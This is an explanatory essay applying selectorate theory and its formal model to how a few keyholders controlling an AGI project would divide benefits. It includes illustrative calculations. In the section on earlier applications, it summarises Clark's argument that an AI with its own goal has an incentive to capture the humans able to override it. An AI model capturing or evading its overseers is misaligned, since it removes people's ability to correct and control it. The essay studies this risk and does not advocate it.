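# Selectorate theory and the control of AGI by a few keyholders

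## The theory, its terms and the question about AGI

Selectorate theory is a political science theory about how leaders stay in power and how that effort shapes what they do in office. Its central claim is that a leader who depends on a few supporters tends to give them private rewards, such as money, posts or licences. With millions of supporters to keep, a leader cannot give each one enough to matter, and does better by providing things that benefit everyone, such as honest courts or safe drinking water.

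Political scientists developed the theory mainly for governments, but it bears on a problem that may arise with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. If a project built such a system and nobody could use it without the consent of a handful of people, those people would have roughly the same role as generals and party bosses in a dictatorship, because the person in charge would have to keep them content before anyone else.

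### Origins and assumptions

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set the theory out in full in their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review article on the theory's use for autocracies, traces the word "selectorate" to earlier studies of authoritarian politics. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues had already published a compact version of the model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002). It describes any political system by two numbers, the size of the group that chooses the leader and the size of the group that keeps the leader in office. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later wrote a popular account, *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011).

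In a Harvard talk in the Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita, one of the inventors of selectorate theory, applied it to "all organizations" and said he and his colleagues had also studied corporations. An AI project is therefore a fair subject for the theory, though the evidence he showed in the talk came from countries.

The argument assumes that leaders want to stay in power, that they need supporters to do so, and that supporters leave a leader who does not reward them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues observe that leaders must hold office to pursue any other political aim, so a reformer has as much reason to stay in power as a thief. The book illustrates the argument with Leopold II, who reigned over an industrialising Belgium with a widening franchise while running the Congo as a private possession, where his agents extracted rubber and ivory by forced labour. He had different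 supporters in the two places. The case is only an illustration, not a test, because Belgium and the colony differed in so many other ways.

For simplicity, the basic model also assumes that everyone with a say wants the same things in the same proportions. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, object that this ignores who the supporters are. They point to South Korea, Taiwan, China and Vietnam, where narrow ruling groups presided over fast growth and large investments in public goods, and conclude that the composition of a ruling coalition matters at least as much as its size. If they are right, who holds the keys to an AGI could matter as much as how many keys there are.

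### The terms

The leader is whoever decides how to spend a group's shared resources, such as a company's chief executive. A challenger is a rival who tries to win over members of the leader's winning coalition, such as a deputy who seeks the support of the chief executive's backers on the board.

The selectorate (S) is everyone with a say in choosing the leader and a chance of joining the winning coalition. It is the electorate in a modern democracy and the shareholders in a listed company. The winning coalition (W) is the group of supporters a leader must keep to stay in power. For an American president, it is the voters who deliver 270 votes in the Electoral College, far fewer people than the whole electorate. S and W also stand for the sizes of the two groups. People outside the selectorate, such as resident foreigners who cannot vote, live with the leader's decisions without a say in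 them.

A private good is a benefit that the leader can confine to chosen people, such as an import licence for a minister's cousin. A public good, such as clean air, reaches everyone once it is provided. Most policies mix the two. National defence protects the whole country but also enriches contractors, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that the size of the private part depends on whether the government opens its contracts to bidding or gives them to cronies. The products of an AGI would divide in the same way. The recipe for a new drug would be a public good if the project published it, but the drug would be a private good if the project kept it for the families of those in charge.

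Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the effect of W with an example. A leader has $1,000, which she can divide among her supporters or spend on a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100, and they will prefer the money. If she needs a hundred, she can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. At fifty supporters, each share of the cash is $20, so they value the two options equally.

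S matters because it affects the loyalty norm, which is supporters' reluctance to defect because a new leader may leave them out. In a mild form of this, a manager puts up with a stingy boss because the next boss would probably bring in a new team. In the model, everyone has some personal affinity for each possible leader, from friendship to shared ideology. Supporters know how well they suit the incumbent, but they learn how well they suit the challenger only after he takes office, when he keeps the people who suit him and drops the others. He can promise a large payment today, but he cannot commit to further payments.

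A defector's chance of a lasting place under the new leader is therefore W/S. (The 2002 article loosely calls this ratio the risk of exclusion, but the risk is 1 − W/S.) If a leader needs ten supporters out of a selectorate of twenty, each defector has an even chance. If the selectorate has a thousand members, the chance is one in a hundred, and the incumbent can keep her ten supporters by giving them much less. The loyalty norm is strongest when W is small relative to S.

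A leader's discretionary resources are what she has left after paying for the coalition's loyalty. In the Harvard talk, Bueno de Mesquita said that a leader might put this money into a Swiss bank account or into civic projects. So the theory allows for a generous ruler, but she funds her generosity from what is left after the coalition is paid.

### Autocracy, monarchy and democracy

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe governments by the size of the selectorate (S) and the size of the winning coalition (W), rather than starting from types of regime. Each familiar type corresponds to a range of values of S and W.

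| | S | W | W/S | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy, such as a one-party state | large | small | close to 0 | private goods, loyal supporters, long tenure |
| Monarchy or military junta | small | small | higher | private goods, supporters who can bargain harder |
| Democracy | large | large | high | mostly public goods, weak loyalty, short tenure |

Russian history shows the difference between the first two rows. Under the tsars only aristocrats could hold the highest posts, so a tsar had a limited number of possible replacements. The Communists abolished the aristocracy, and Stalin could promote anyone, including Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family. His subordinates knew how easily he could replace them and behaved accordingly.

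Randall Holcombe, reviewing the 2003 book for the Independent Institute, identifies the puzzle the theory tries to solve: democracies seem to give their citizens more peace and prosperity, yet autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders. The theory's explanation is that an autocrat who diverted money from his generals to schools would govern better but endanger his own position.

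### A director and seven keyholders

Definitions of AGI vary a little. *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?* quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system could do much of the work for which leaders now need people, and that could change which people a leader must please.

Multi-key control is a rule that a set number of keyholders, at least two, must agree to any command given to the AGI. A keyholder is a person whose consent counts towards that number. Charities that require two signatures on every cheque use a simple version of the rule.

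A hypothetical AGI project has a director and seven keyholders. Five of the seven must agree before the system takes on any major task, and five of the seven can replace the director. The director is the leader, the seven keyholders are the selectorate, and the five whose support she relies on are the winning coalition. A challenger might be another senior manager who wants her job. The winning coalition's share of the selectorate, W/S, is 5/7, or about 0.71.

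This puts the project nearest to a monarchy or a junta. Rewarding five people privately takes few resources, which favours private goods under the theory. But any keyholder who defects has a 71 per cent chance of joining the next coalition, so loyalty is weak, and the director would have to pass most of the benefits on to the five and keep little for herself. These are inferences from the theory, and nobody has observed such a project.

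The inference also depends on rules that "five of seven" doesn't specify. If the keyholders can veto uses of the AGI but cannot remove the director, fear of exclusion by a new leader no longer affects their choices. (A board with no leader needs a different model.) If the director can dismiss keyholders and fill their seats from two hundred senior staff, the pool of possible supporters is about 200, and W/S falls to about 2.5 per cent. The project still needs five signatures, but the director can replace keyholders who refuse to sign, which puts them in the position of Stalin's subordinates.

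Some people without keys could also stop the project by refusing to cooperate. Engineers keep the system running, and chip suppliers can withhold hardware. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a case where only a few people control the computing resources and supply lines that an AI needs, which gives them leverage over the AI that everyone else lacks. Soldiers and police have been essential to every government so far. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus. It also describes states that live on oil rents and depend less on their citizens. Such rents are an example of free resources, meaning government revenue that does not depend on citizens' work.

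AGI might remove some of these people from the coalition. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could replace military and government personnel with AI systems loyal to them alone, and so no longer need human supporters for a coup. The essay *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* goes further, claiming that whoever controls a superintelligent AI can defeat any opposition. If these forecasts hold, the seven keys protect anyone only as long as the system rejects orders that lack five approvals. If the AGI obeyed the director without those approvals, the director would need no human coalition, whatever the project's charter required. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* raises the same difficulty for ordinary dictatorships, where the selectorate and the winning coalition are hard to identify if formal institutions are missing or make no difference.

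The example raises the questions of whether the five would favour their own circle over everyone else and what would change if the director had to satisfy more people. Neither answer seems obvious. In the $1,000 calculation, five supporters would get $200 each and seven would get about $143 each. Both amounts are far above the $20 public good, so requiring all seven to agree would not change the choice. But a public good from an AGI might be worth a great deal to the keyholders. If the public good in the calculation had been worth $250 to each person, even a coalition of five would have chosen it.

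### Earlier applications to AI

Nobody appears to have published a selectorate model of a keyholder group. Writers on AI do mention the theory, usually in a sentence or two. In online discussions of AI risk, some people argue that AI reduces the number of people a winning coalition needs, that political systems will then favour smaller groups, and that those groups will race to consolidate their position. They offer no model or data. The blogger demonstrandom (2026), in *Does AI Make Totalitarianism More Likely?*, lists selectorate theory and the resource curse as reasons why less dependence on human labour might favour authoritarian rule.

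In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) makes a related argument about an AI with a goal of its own and a small group of humans who can override it. As in selectorate theory, much depends on how few people hold a power that affects everyone. But while the leader in selectorate theory rewards the small group for its support, Clark treats the group as a safeguard that the AI has an incentive to capture. An AI that adds up welfare across a whole population would count the harm of capturing its overseers only in proportion to their share of that population, and seven keyholders among eight billion people make up less than one part in a billion. The result holds only under certain conditions, including that the AI sees no value in being corrected. An AI that expected oversight to be useful would weigh the matter differently. Clark's argument gives a further reason to worry about small groups, but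 he does not ask what the keyholders themselves would want.

In an interview about his research on dictators and their elites, the political scientist José Kaire comes close to the theory without naming it. He suggests that China's AI sector may be producing new elites whose success depends on their relationship with Xi Jinping (Kaire 2026, *Strong economies, strongman leaders*). These new elites could become an alternative base of support and give Xi more room to act against the established elite. In selectorate terms, this would enlarge the pool of replacements and so strengthen the loyalty norm, without changing W. Kaire adds that nobody yet knows how far the process goes.

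Other papers on AI and concentrated power take different approaches. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the possibility that human-level AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the historical reasons why elites shared power, chiefly their need for soldiers and educated workers, and finds that automation weakens most of these reasons. These works deal with whole societies, where millions of people are excluded from power, and say little about bargaining inside a small committee. *Extreme power concentration*, written by someone in the field, says that far too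 few people work on even this wider subject and names only three organisations that do, along with some scattered individuals.

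## How coalition size divides the benefits: the formal model

The $1,000 example explains why a leader with few supporters prefers to pay them in cash, but it leaves out rivals and anything the leader keeps for herself. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) sets out a version of the formal model that includes both and rests on a few short equations. In the model, a leader has to give her supporters at least as much as they could expect from a challenger, and the cost of doing so determines how much she can keep and how much reaches the public.

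### The players and the budget

In the model, the selectorate and the winning coalition belong to a population of N people. Play runs in rounds with no fixed end. At the start of each round, the leader names her coalition and proposes a quantity g of public goods for everyone and a quantity z of private goods for each coalition member. The challenger names a coalition of the same size, including at least one of the leader's own supporters, and makes a rival proposal. The selectorate then chooses between them. The leader loses office if even one member of her coalition sides with the challenger.

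Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also let the population revolt. The calculations below leave out revolt, so their model reduces to the one in *The Logic of Political Survival*.

Neither rival can spend more than the government has. If revenue is a fixed sum R, the budget is

pg + Wz ≤ R

where p is the price of one unit of public goods. A unit of private goods costs 1 for each person who gets it, so giving z to the whole coalition costs Wz. The size of the coalition therefore acts as the price of private goods. A sixth supporter makes them 20 per cent dearer than they were with five, while the price of public goods stays the same. (In the full model the government also taxes citizens' work, which brings in more when people are healthy and well informed.)

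A coalition member's satisfaction, or utility, is v(g) + u(z), the value of public goods g plus the value of private goods z. Both values rise with quantity, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. People outside the coalition get only v(g).

### What a challenger can promise

The challenger spends the whole budget in his first round, since money he holds back is no use to him if he loses. He chooses the mix that his coalition would like best. At that mix, the last dollar he spends on public goods adds as much to each member's utility as the last dollar he spends on private goods:

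v′(g)/p = u′(z)/W

Here v′ and u′ stand for the extra utility from one more unit. The best quantities he can offer are ĝ and ẑ.

The challenger cannot commit to keeping the people who put him in power, so from the second round on, a defector has only a W/S chance of receiving private goods. She will enjoy public goods whether he keeps her or not.

A supporter who is thinking of defecting has to weigh one good round against all the later ones. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a reward worth 1 in the next round. All future rounds together count as much as d/(1 − d) rounds today, which comes to 1.22 when d is 0.55. If g\* and z\* are the quantities that an established leader provides, defecting is worth

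v(ĝ) + u(ẑ) + [d/(1 − d)] × [v(g\*) + (W/S)u(z\*)]

### What the leader has to pay

A supporter who stays loyal gets v(g) + u(z) now and v(g\*) + u(z\*) in every later round. Her place is safe, because the leader already knows that she suits her. The leader survives if staying is worth at least as much as defecting. The future public goods appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the survival constraint:

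v(g) + u(z) + [d/(1 − d)] × (1 − W/S) × u(z\*) ≥ v(ĝ) + u(ẑ)

The third term represents the loyalty norm. It is the value of a secure place in the coalition, and it allows the leader to give supporters less than the challenger offers. It grows when supporters care more about the future and when W is small relative to S. If W equals S, every defector is sure of a place in the next coalition, so the term is zero and the leader has to match the challenger's whole offer.

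She keeps R − pg − Wz, so she then chooses the cheapest package that satisfies the constraint. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's version, she decides only about the current round and takes future private goods as given, so she divides spending between public and private goods by the same rule as the challenger. With fixed revenue and the square-root utilities used below, her package is smaller than his but has the same proportions.

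The leader always survives in this equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own choices. The model therefore does not directly predict how often leaders fall. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat the money the leader has left as a measure of how safe she is.

### A worked example with fixed revenue

The shares below are illustrative calculations from the model, not published findings, and assume no tax revenue and no threat of revolt. As in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, the utility functions are square roots, v(g) = √g and u(z) = √z, so four times as much of a good gives twice the satisfaction.

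With square roots, the rule for the best mix becomes √g/√z = W/p. Of any sum that a leader or challenger pays out, the fraction W/(W + p) then goes to public goods and the rest to private goods. A challenger who spends all of R in this way gives each coalition member a utility of

√(R(W + p)/(pW))

The leader repeats the same policy every round, so z equals z\* and the survival constraint shortens to

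√g + a√z = √(R(W + p)/(pW)), with a = (1 − dW/S)/(1 − d)

The number a is the weight that the leader's private goods carry with her supporters, because they come with a secure place. It equals 1 when W = S and approaches 1/(1 − d) when W is tiny relative to S. Replacing √g with (W/p)√z gives the value of z, and adding up pg and Wz gives the share of revenue that she pays out:

((W + p)/(W + ap))²

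R has dropped out, so the shares are the same for a rich project and a poor one.

The illustration sets p, the price of public goods, at 200 and d at 0.55. At that price, one unit of public goods costs as much as giving one unit of private goods to each of 200 people. The selectorate has 10,000 members in the first three rows.

| Winning coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Leader keeps | Coalition's private goods | Public goods |
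|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 79% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 10,000 | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 4% | 92% |
| 5 | 7 | 44% | 54% | 1.4% |

Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 100.

When the coalition grows from 5 to 300, private goods fall only from 20 to 18 per cent of revenue, though 60 times as many people now share them. Nearly all the new spending on public goods comes out of the leader's own share. Growing from 300 to 5,000 cuts the leader's share by a further 49 percentage points and private goods by about 15. The coalition is then a majority, and almost everything it gets is public goods, which the other half of the selectorate enjoys too.

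### A large selectorate and fixed seats

The first and last rows both describe a project whose director needs the support of five people. In the first, she can draw replacements from 10,000 staff. In the last, she needs five of the seven people who hold permanent seats, like the keyholders in the hypothetical AGI project.

Suppose the AGI's output is worth $1,000 a round. Whether there are 10,000 possible replacements or only seven fixed seats, a challenger would offer each of his five supporters about $195 and spend $24 on public goods, which gives each supporter a utility of 14.3 in that round. With 10,000 possible replacements, a defector has a one in 2,000 chance of a lasting place, so she can expect almost nothing afterwards, and the director can keep her loyal with $41 a round. With seven fixed seats, her chance is five in seven, so defecting gives her a utility of 14.3 in the first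 round and an average of 7.7 in each later one. To make loyalty worth as much, the director has to provide a utility of 10.7 in every round, which takes about $109 for each of the five.

Fixed seats raise a keyholder's pay by a factor of about 2.7, and most of the money comes from the director. Spending on public goods rises by the same factor, but only from $5 to $14. The size of the selectorate affects how much the director pays out. The division of that payout depends on W and p, which are the same in both rows, so public goods receive only 2.4 per cent of it in each. If an AGI project behaved like this model, tenure for keyholders would protect them from the director and do very little for anyone else.

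The director still keeps 44 per cent, which is more than one might expect when W/S = 0.71. Even a two-in-seven chance of exclusion is worth avoiding when exclusion is permanent and nearly all the benefits are private.

These results depend on the rule for removing a leader. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's version, the leader falls as soon as one of her W supporters defects. The 2002 article by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also requires the challenger to gather W supporters. If that takes five votes out of seven, three loyal keyholders can block him, because he can get at most four. The director then needs to pay only those three, and with the same utilities she keeps 79 per cent, as much as if she could recruit from 10,000 people.

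Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this a blocking equilibrium. It applies when W is more than (S + 1)/2, and it reverses some of the usual results. If a challenger needed six votes instead of five, the director could survive with two loyal keyholders and spend less of her payout on public goods.

The hypothetical project has features of both rules. Five of its seven keyholders must vote to replace the director, so three supporters are enough to keep her in office. But she also needs five approvals for every major task, so with only three supporters she couldn't use the AGI for any of them. The 44 per cent figure fits a project whose director loses the job when she can't get five approvals, and the 79 per cent figure fits one where she can keep it during a deadlock.

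### The assumptions behind the figures

The next table starts from the case of five supporters and seven fixed seats and changes one assumption at a time. The last row is an exception and uses a simpler model. These figures are also illustrations.

| Change | Leader keeps | Keyholders' private goods | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 1.4% |
| Patient keyholders (d = 0.9) | 92% | 8% | 0.2% |
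| Cheap public goods (p = 5) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| A place is as safe with the challenger as with the leader | 0% | 98% | 2.4% |
| Three loyal keyholders can block a challenger | 79% | 21% | 0.3% |
| One round, with a single all-or-nothing public good | 29% | 71% | 0% |

In this model, patience makes it harder for a group to hold its leader to account. The leader can offer supporters a secure stream of future payments to compete with a challenger's large immediate payment, so the more they care about the future, the less she has to give them. People often expect patience to have the opposite effect, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that this result is contrary to much of the research on cooperation.

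The right value of d for an AGI project is unknown. It depends partly on how long a round lasts, because a person who discounts next year heavily may hardly discount next month. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use 0.5 in their numerical example, which would lower the director's share from 44 to 39 per cent. A value of 0.9 would raise it to 92 per cent. The table of shares therefore greatly understates the uncertainty in the split between director and keyholders. Public goods stay below 2 per cent of revenue over the same range of d.

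**The price of public goods.** When the price of public goods, p, is 5, the same as the number of supporters, half of the payout goes to public goods. An AGI might bring some prices down that far. Once it has designed a drug for the keyholders' families, publishing the recipe costs very little, and five self-interested people would have no reason in this model to object unless publication made the drug less valuable to them, for instance because they meant to sell it. The low public share in the basic case thus applies to benefits that use up something scarce, such as the AGI's working time. The fixed price of 200 comes from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example, not from an estimate about AI.

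Square-root utility guarantees at least a little spending on both kinds of goods, because the first unit of either is extremely valuable. The lecture slides in the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023) use a simpler model without this feature. It has a single round, each dollar of private goods is worth as much as the last, and the public good is all or nothing. The public good costs p and is worth 1 to every citizen. Each of the leader's W supporters compares that 1 with her share of the money saved by not providing it, p/W, so the leader provides the good only if p is less than W. If the good costs 200, a leader with 201 supporters would provide it and one with 199 would not, however many citizens would benefit.

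In the University of Chicago slides, the challenger has a different threshold from the leader. The private goods he promises are worth less to each person than the leader's, so he offers the public good whenever p is less than S. With a selectorate of 10,000 and a public good that costs 200, the challenger would offer it, but a leader with five supporters would not. With seven fixed seats, neither would, so in this version permanent seats remove the challenger's reason to campaign on public goods.

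The square root is one of many possible utility functions, and the choice determines how strongly coalition size affects the mix of goods. For a coalition of five, public goods make up 2.4 per cent of the payout under the square root. They would make up 23 per cent under the fourth root, where people tire of each good much faster, and less than 0.01 per cent under an exponent of three quarters, where utility is closer to a straight line. In all three cases, a larger coalition moves the mix towards public goods.

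The model counts only what each supporter gets for herself. A keyholder who also cared about the people outside the coalition would value the public good more. With the square-root utilities, five keyholders who valued it about 6.3 times as highly as the model assumes would want half the payout spent on it. That is a lot of extra weight, but perhaps not too much to expect from someone who considers what a cure would do for millions of patients. The formula gives very different results for five such people than for five indifferent ones, and it cannot predict which kind will hold the keys.

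Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also deliberately keep supporters' personal attachments to leaders, called affinities, small in the model. If affinities were strong enough, and the coalition were no more than about half of the selectorate, a leader could stay in power without giving anybody anything.

The leader's savings depend on her supporters being sure of their places in her coalition and unsure of their places in the challenger's. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, considers the case where they are equally unsure of both. The leader then has no advantage, so she has to match the challenger's full offer and keeps nothing. Zeilberger mentions the Derg, the council that ruled Ethiopia in the 1970s, where factional fights made every seat precarious and destroyed nearly all of the chief founders by the end of the decade. Zeilberger regards both full certainty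 about the leader and equal uncertainty as unrealistic, since people always know a little more about a leader they have already served under.

In his talk for the Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita describes how that knowledge builds up. Supporters who have survived several reshuffles grow more confident of their places, so the longer the leader stays, the less she spends to keep their support. A new director would therefore have to be more generous than the basic case implies, and a long-serving one could be less generous.

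This assumption may also fail in the opposite way in a group of seven, because keyholders who have worked together for years could probably guess which of them a particular deputy would keep. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three members, so at least three of the director's supporters would know that their places were safe with the deputy. They could defect without risk, and the director would have to pay out everything. This is an inference from a model built for countries, where few supporters know a challenger so well.

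**The leader's planning.** Zeilberger also derives a different rule for the leader's mix of goods, which in effect lets her choose present and future private goods together. A lasting promise of private goods gives supporters more to lose by defecting, so she relies on them more. In the fixed-revenue example, this rule changes the row for 300 supporters from 54, 18 and 28 per cent to about 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The row for seven fixed seats barely changes. The figures for middle-sized coalitions therefore depend most on how one solves the model.

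When revenue comes from taxes rather than being fixed, even a leader with a small coalition has a selfish reason to keep people productive. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example, which includes taxes, a leader with 39 supporters provides about half as many public goods as one with 662.

### What the leader does with the rest

In the 2002 article, a leader who stays in office gets the value of holding it plus whatever revenue she has not spent on public goods or on her coalition. That leftover revenue counts the same whether she buys a yacht or vaccinates a village, so the equations determine how much she has left but not how she uses it. The public goods column therefore shows what political pressure alone would make her provide.

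Suppose a director wants to spend as much as possible on public goods and still keep her job. If everyone expects later directors to follow the same policy, she could spend about 85 per cent of revenue on public goods when she has five supporters and 10,000 possible replacements for them. With seven fixed seats, she could spend only about 56 per cent, because she would have to pay the keyholders more. Those higher payments would also leave a selfish director with less for herself. Political pressure would make a selfish director spend 0.5 per cent of revenue on public goods in the first case and 1.4 per cent in the second, so in both cases the director's character matters far more to the public than the change in the rules.

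Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest that a leader could stay in power longer by keeping a reserve to compensate her supporters in a crisis. This is speculation because their model does not include crises. If they are right, a director who feared losing power would keep money that a secure one might give away.

This analysis assumes that the leader can use the leftover resources without anyone's approval. A dictator with a bank account can, but the director of the hypothetical AGI project needs five approvals even for tasks she wants done for herself or for the public. If those approvals bind her, she does not fully control the 44 per cent, and the keyholders could demand something in return each time she uses it. The model does not include this bargaining, because its supporters only choose between two leaders and never vote on particular projects.

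## What changes in the model when AGI replaces human labour

The calculations so far assumed that the leader has a fixed sum to spend. When she taxes people's work instead, as in the full model of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, she gains from the roads and schools that keep them productive. An AGI that did people's work would remove that reason to provide roads and schools. It could also change the size of the revenue, the cost of public goods, how strongly the keyholders want more, and the number of people the leader needs. Some of these changes would help the public.

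### Revenue that does not depend on workers

Government revenue in the full model is

R + N × t × f(g)

where R is free resources, such as oil rents or foreign aid, N the number of residents, t the tax rate and f(g) what each resident produces when the government provides g units of public goods. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, N is 10,000, t is 0.5, R is 1,000 and f(g) is the square root of g. Revenue is then 1,000 + 5,000√g.

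One more unit of public goods brings in 2,500/√g of extra tax and costs 200, so it pays for itself until g, the number of units provided, reaches about 156. A leader who cared only about money, with no rivals and no supporters to please, would still provide those 156 units.

Her coalition's wishes add to that. A further unit really costs her 200 − 2,500/√g, once she has collected the extra tax. Balancing its value to a supporter against the value of private goods, as in the fixed-revenue case, gives

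√g = 12.5 + (W/200)√z

The 12.5 comes from taxed labour and is the same for every coalition size, so it disappears if AGI does all the work. The other term comes from politics and is small when W, the size of the winning coalition, is small.

The next table compares an economy of taxed workers with one where the leader receives the same total revenue but none of it depends on the public. The calculations are again illustrative and assume a discount factor of 0.55, a selectorate of 10,000 and no revolt.

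| Winning coalition (W) | Public goods with taxed labour | Public goods with the same revenue and no labour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 | 1.7 | −99% |
| 300 | 368 | 134 | −64% |
| 5,000 | 608 | 571 | −6% |

With taxed labour, the leader with five supporters spends 180 units, or 53 per cent of revenue, on public goods, but 156 of those units are an investment that she recovers in tax. Without labour, she spends half of one per cent of revenue on public goods. Her own share and her supporters' private goods both roughly double, although total revenue is unchanged. The leader with 5,000 supporters hardly changes her policy, because she was already providing most public goods to please her supporters.

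Fixing the number of keyholders at seven does little to reduce the fall in public goods. With five supporters drawn from those seven, public goods still drop from about 195 units to 4.8. The result does not depend on the choice of discount factor, since a value of 0.5 gives 182 and 2.1 units for the first row of the table.

A leader could also lose most of her financial interest in the public while half the tax base was still in place. In this example, the amount of public goods that pays for itself varies with the square of what the leader can collect from each worker, so if automation halved that sum, the amount would fall from 156 units to 39. This result depends on the square-root production function, and a different function would change the timing.

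*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument without a formal model. It compares AGI with oil in rentier states, which live mainly on income from a natural resource. These states often neglect their people, and Drago and Laine argue that they do so because better schools would not earn them more money. They expect governments and companies that live on AI income to face the same incentive. An earlier essay that they reworked for the series, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, also argues that labour-replacing AI makes factories and data centres more important relative to people, which reduces society's incentive to care about people.

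Selectorate theory supports this argument for AGI better than it does for oil. Suppose the leader with five supporters strikes oil and her free resources rise from 1,000 to 100,000, while her people work as before. Her public goods rise from 180 units to about 205. However rich she is, any school that pays for itself is still worth building. In this version of the model, which leaves out revolt, free resources do no harm by themselves. The damage comes from labour losing its value, which oil seldom causes across a whole workforce but AGI by definition could. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add the threat of revolt, free resources can make a ruler with few supporters cut the public goods that help people organise.

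In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine point out that an oil state still needs people to manage its income and staff its army, and that oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. They expect neither limit to apply to AI. They would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun if governments came to depend on taxes from AI companies as much as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent, while corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022.

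It is less clear that a government would receive the money. Oil usually lies under land that the state controls, whereas a company might own the AGI. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall as more people need welfare payments, forcing governments to make a deal with the AI sector over corporate and capital taxes. The sector would then have a say in what the state finances. In selectorate terms, the owners of AI would have joined the winning coalition. Carvalho also imagines a wealthy family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow the family's food and clean its houses. Nobody sells anything or earns a wage, so there is nothing to tax. AGI income is "free" only for whoever controls the system, which in the hypothetical project means the director and her keyholders.

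An AGI project would still need some public goods. Data centres need a reliable power grid, protection from floods and attack, and courts that enforce contracts with suppliers. People who live nearby would share some of the benefit. *The Intelligence Curse* describes a parallel in rentier states, which invest just enough to get the oil out of the ground and to the ports. How much the public gained would depend on how far its needs overlap with those of the machines, which is a lot for electricity and close to nothing for primary schools.

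The project might also need customers. A company that sells AI services to the public loses money when the public becomes poor, so it has some interest in people's incomes. Drago and Laine argue that companies could trade among themselves in land, energy, chips and robots, and that much of the economy could run without human consumers. Carvalho thinks the average person would matter as a consumer only while they still had some wealth to spend. Neither claim rests on data, but the model gives both some support. Encouraging customers to spend is worthwhile only if it brings in more than it costs, and paying people so that they can buy from you does not.

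Automation may also stop short of replacing everyone. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, separates "full automation" from "quasi-automation", where AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers. He thought quasi-automation more likely, though he was writing before ChatGPT. Under quasi-automation, a leader would still gain from keeping the workers she taxed educated and healthy. But Boix warns that AI firms that need only a fraction of the labour force may resist broad public spending that is of little use to them. In the equations, N would shrink to the number of people still worth employing, and the self-financing amount would shrink in proportion to N².

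### Whether growth could make up the loss

The comparison holds revenue constant for simplicity, but few people who expect AGI think total output would stay the same. With square-root utilities, the share of revenue spent on public goods does not depend on how large revenue is, so public goods grow in proportion to it. Revenue would have to rise about 104-fold for a leader with five supporters and 10,000 possible replacements to provide 180 units of public goods again. A discount factor of 0.5 lowers that to 85-fold, and seven fixed seats lower it to about 40-fold.

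A hundredfold rise takes more than 150 years at 3 per cent growth a year, and about 18 years at 30 per cent. Some economists take very fast growth seriously. Carvalho cites a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which AI that automates the production of ideas brings infinite income per person within a finite time. This result is not a forecast, but it shows how growth can speed up further growth when research no longer depends on human researchers. If something like it happened, half of one per cent of the resulting revenue could buy more public goods than a government that depends on majority support provides today.

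Carvalho himself explores a scenario where the take-off never happens. People who cannot compete with AI stop learning skills, their children have fewer working adults to learn from, and human productivity collapses. Measured GDP might even shrink as rich households produce for themselves instead of buying. But the resources of a small ruling group, which are the revenue in the model, could still rise while GDP fell, because robots that work for their owner produce real goods whether or not statisticians can count them.

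Even with the full hundredfold growth, outsiders would lose their income from work. Under taxed labour in the example, each resident produces about 13.4 units of output and keeps half after tax. The model does not count this private income in anyone's utility, but real workers would miss it. The leader and her five supporters would have about 220 times what they had before.

Outsiders would also depend on decisions they could not influence. If a later director needed three supporters instead of five, public goods would fall by 40 per cent even if revenue stayed the same. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that abundance could keep people alive and comfortable through a great deal of turmoil, but doubt that any arrangement in which those people have no power would be stable in the long run. The model supports part of that worry, because outsiders do not control revenue, which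 sets the level of public goods, or the coalition size and price of public goods, which set their share of revenue.

### Cheap public goods and restricted access

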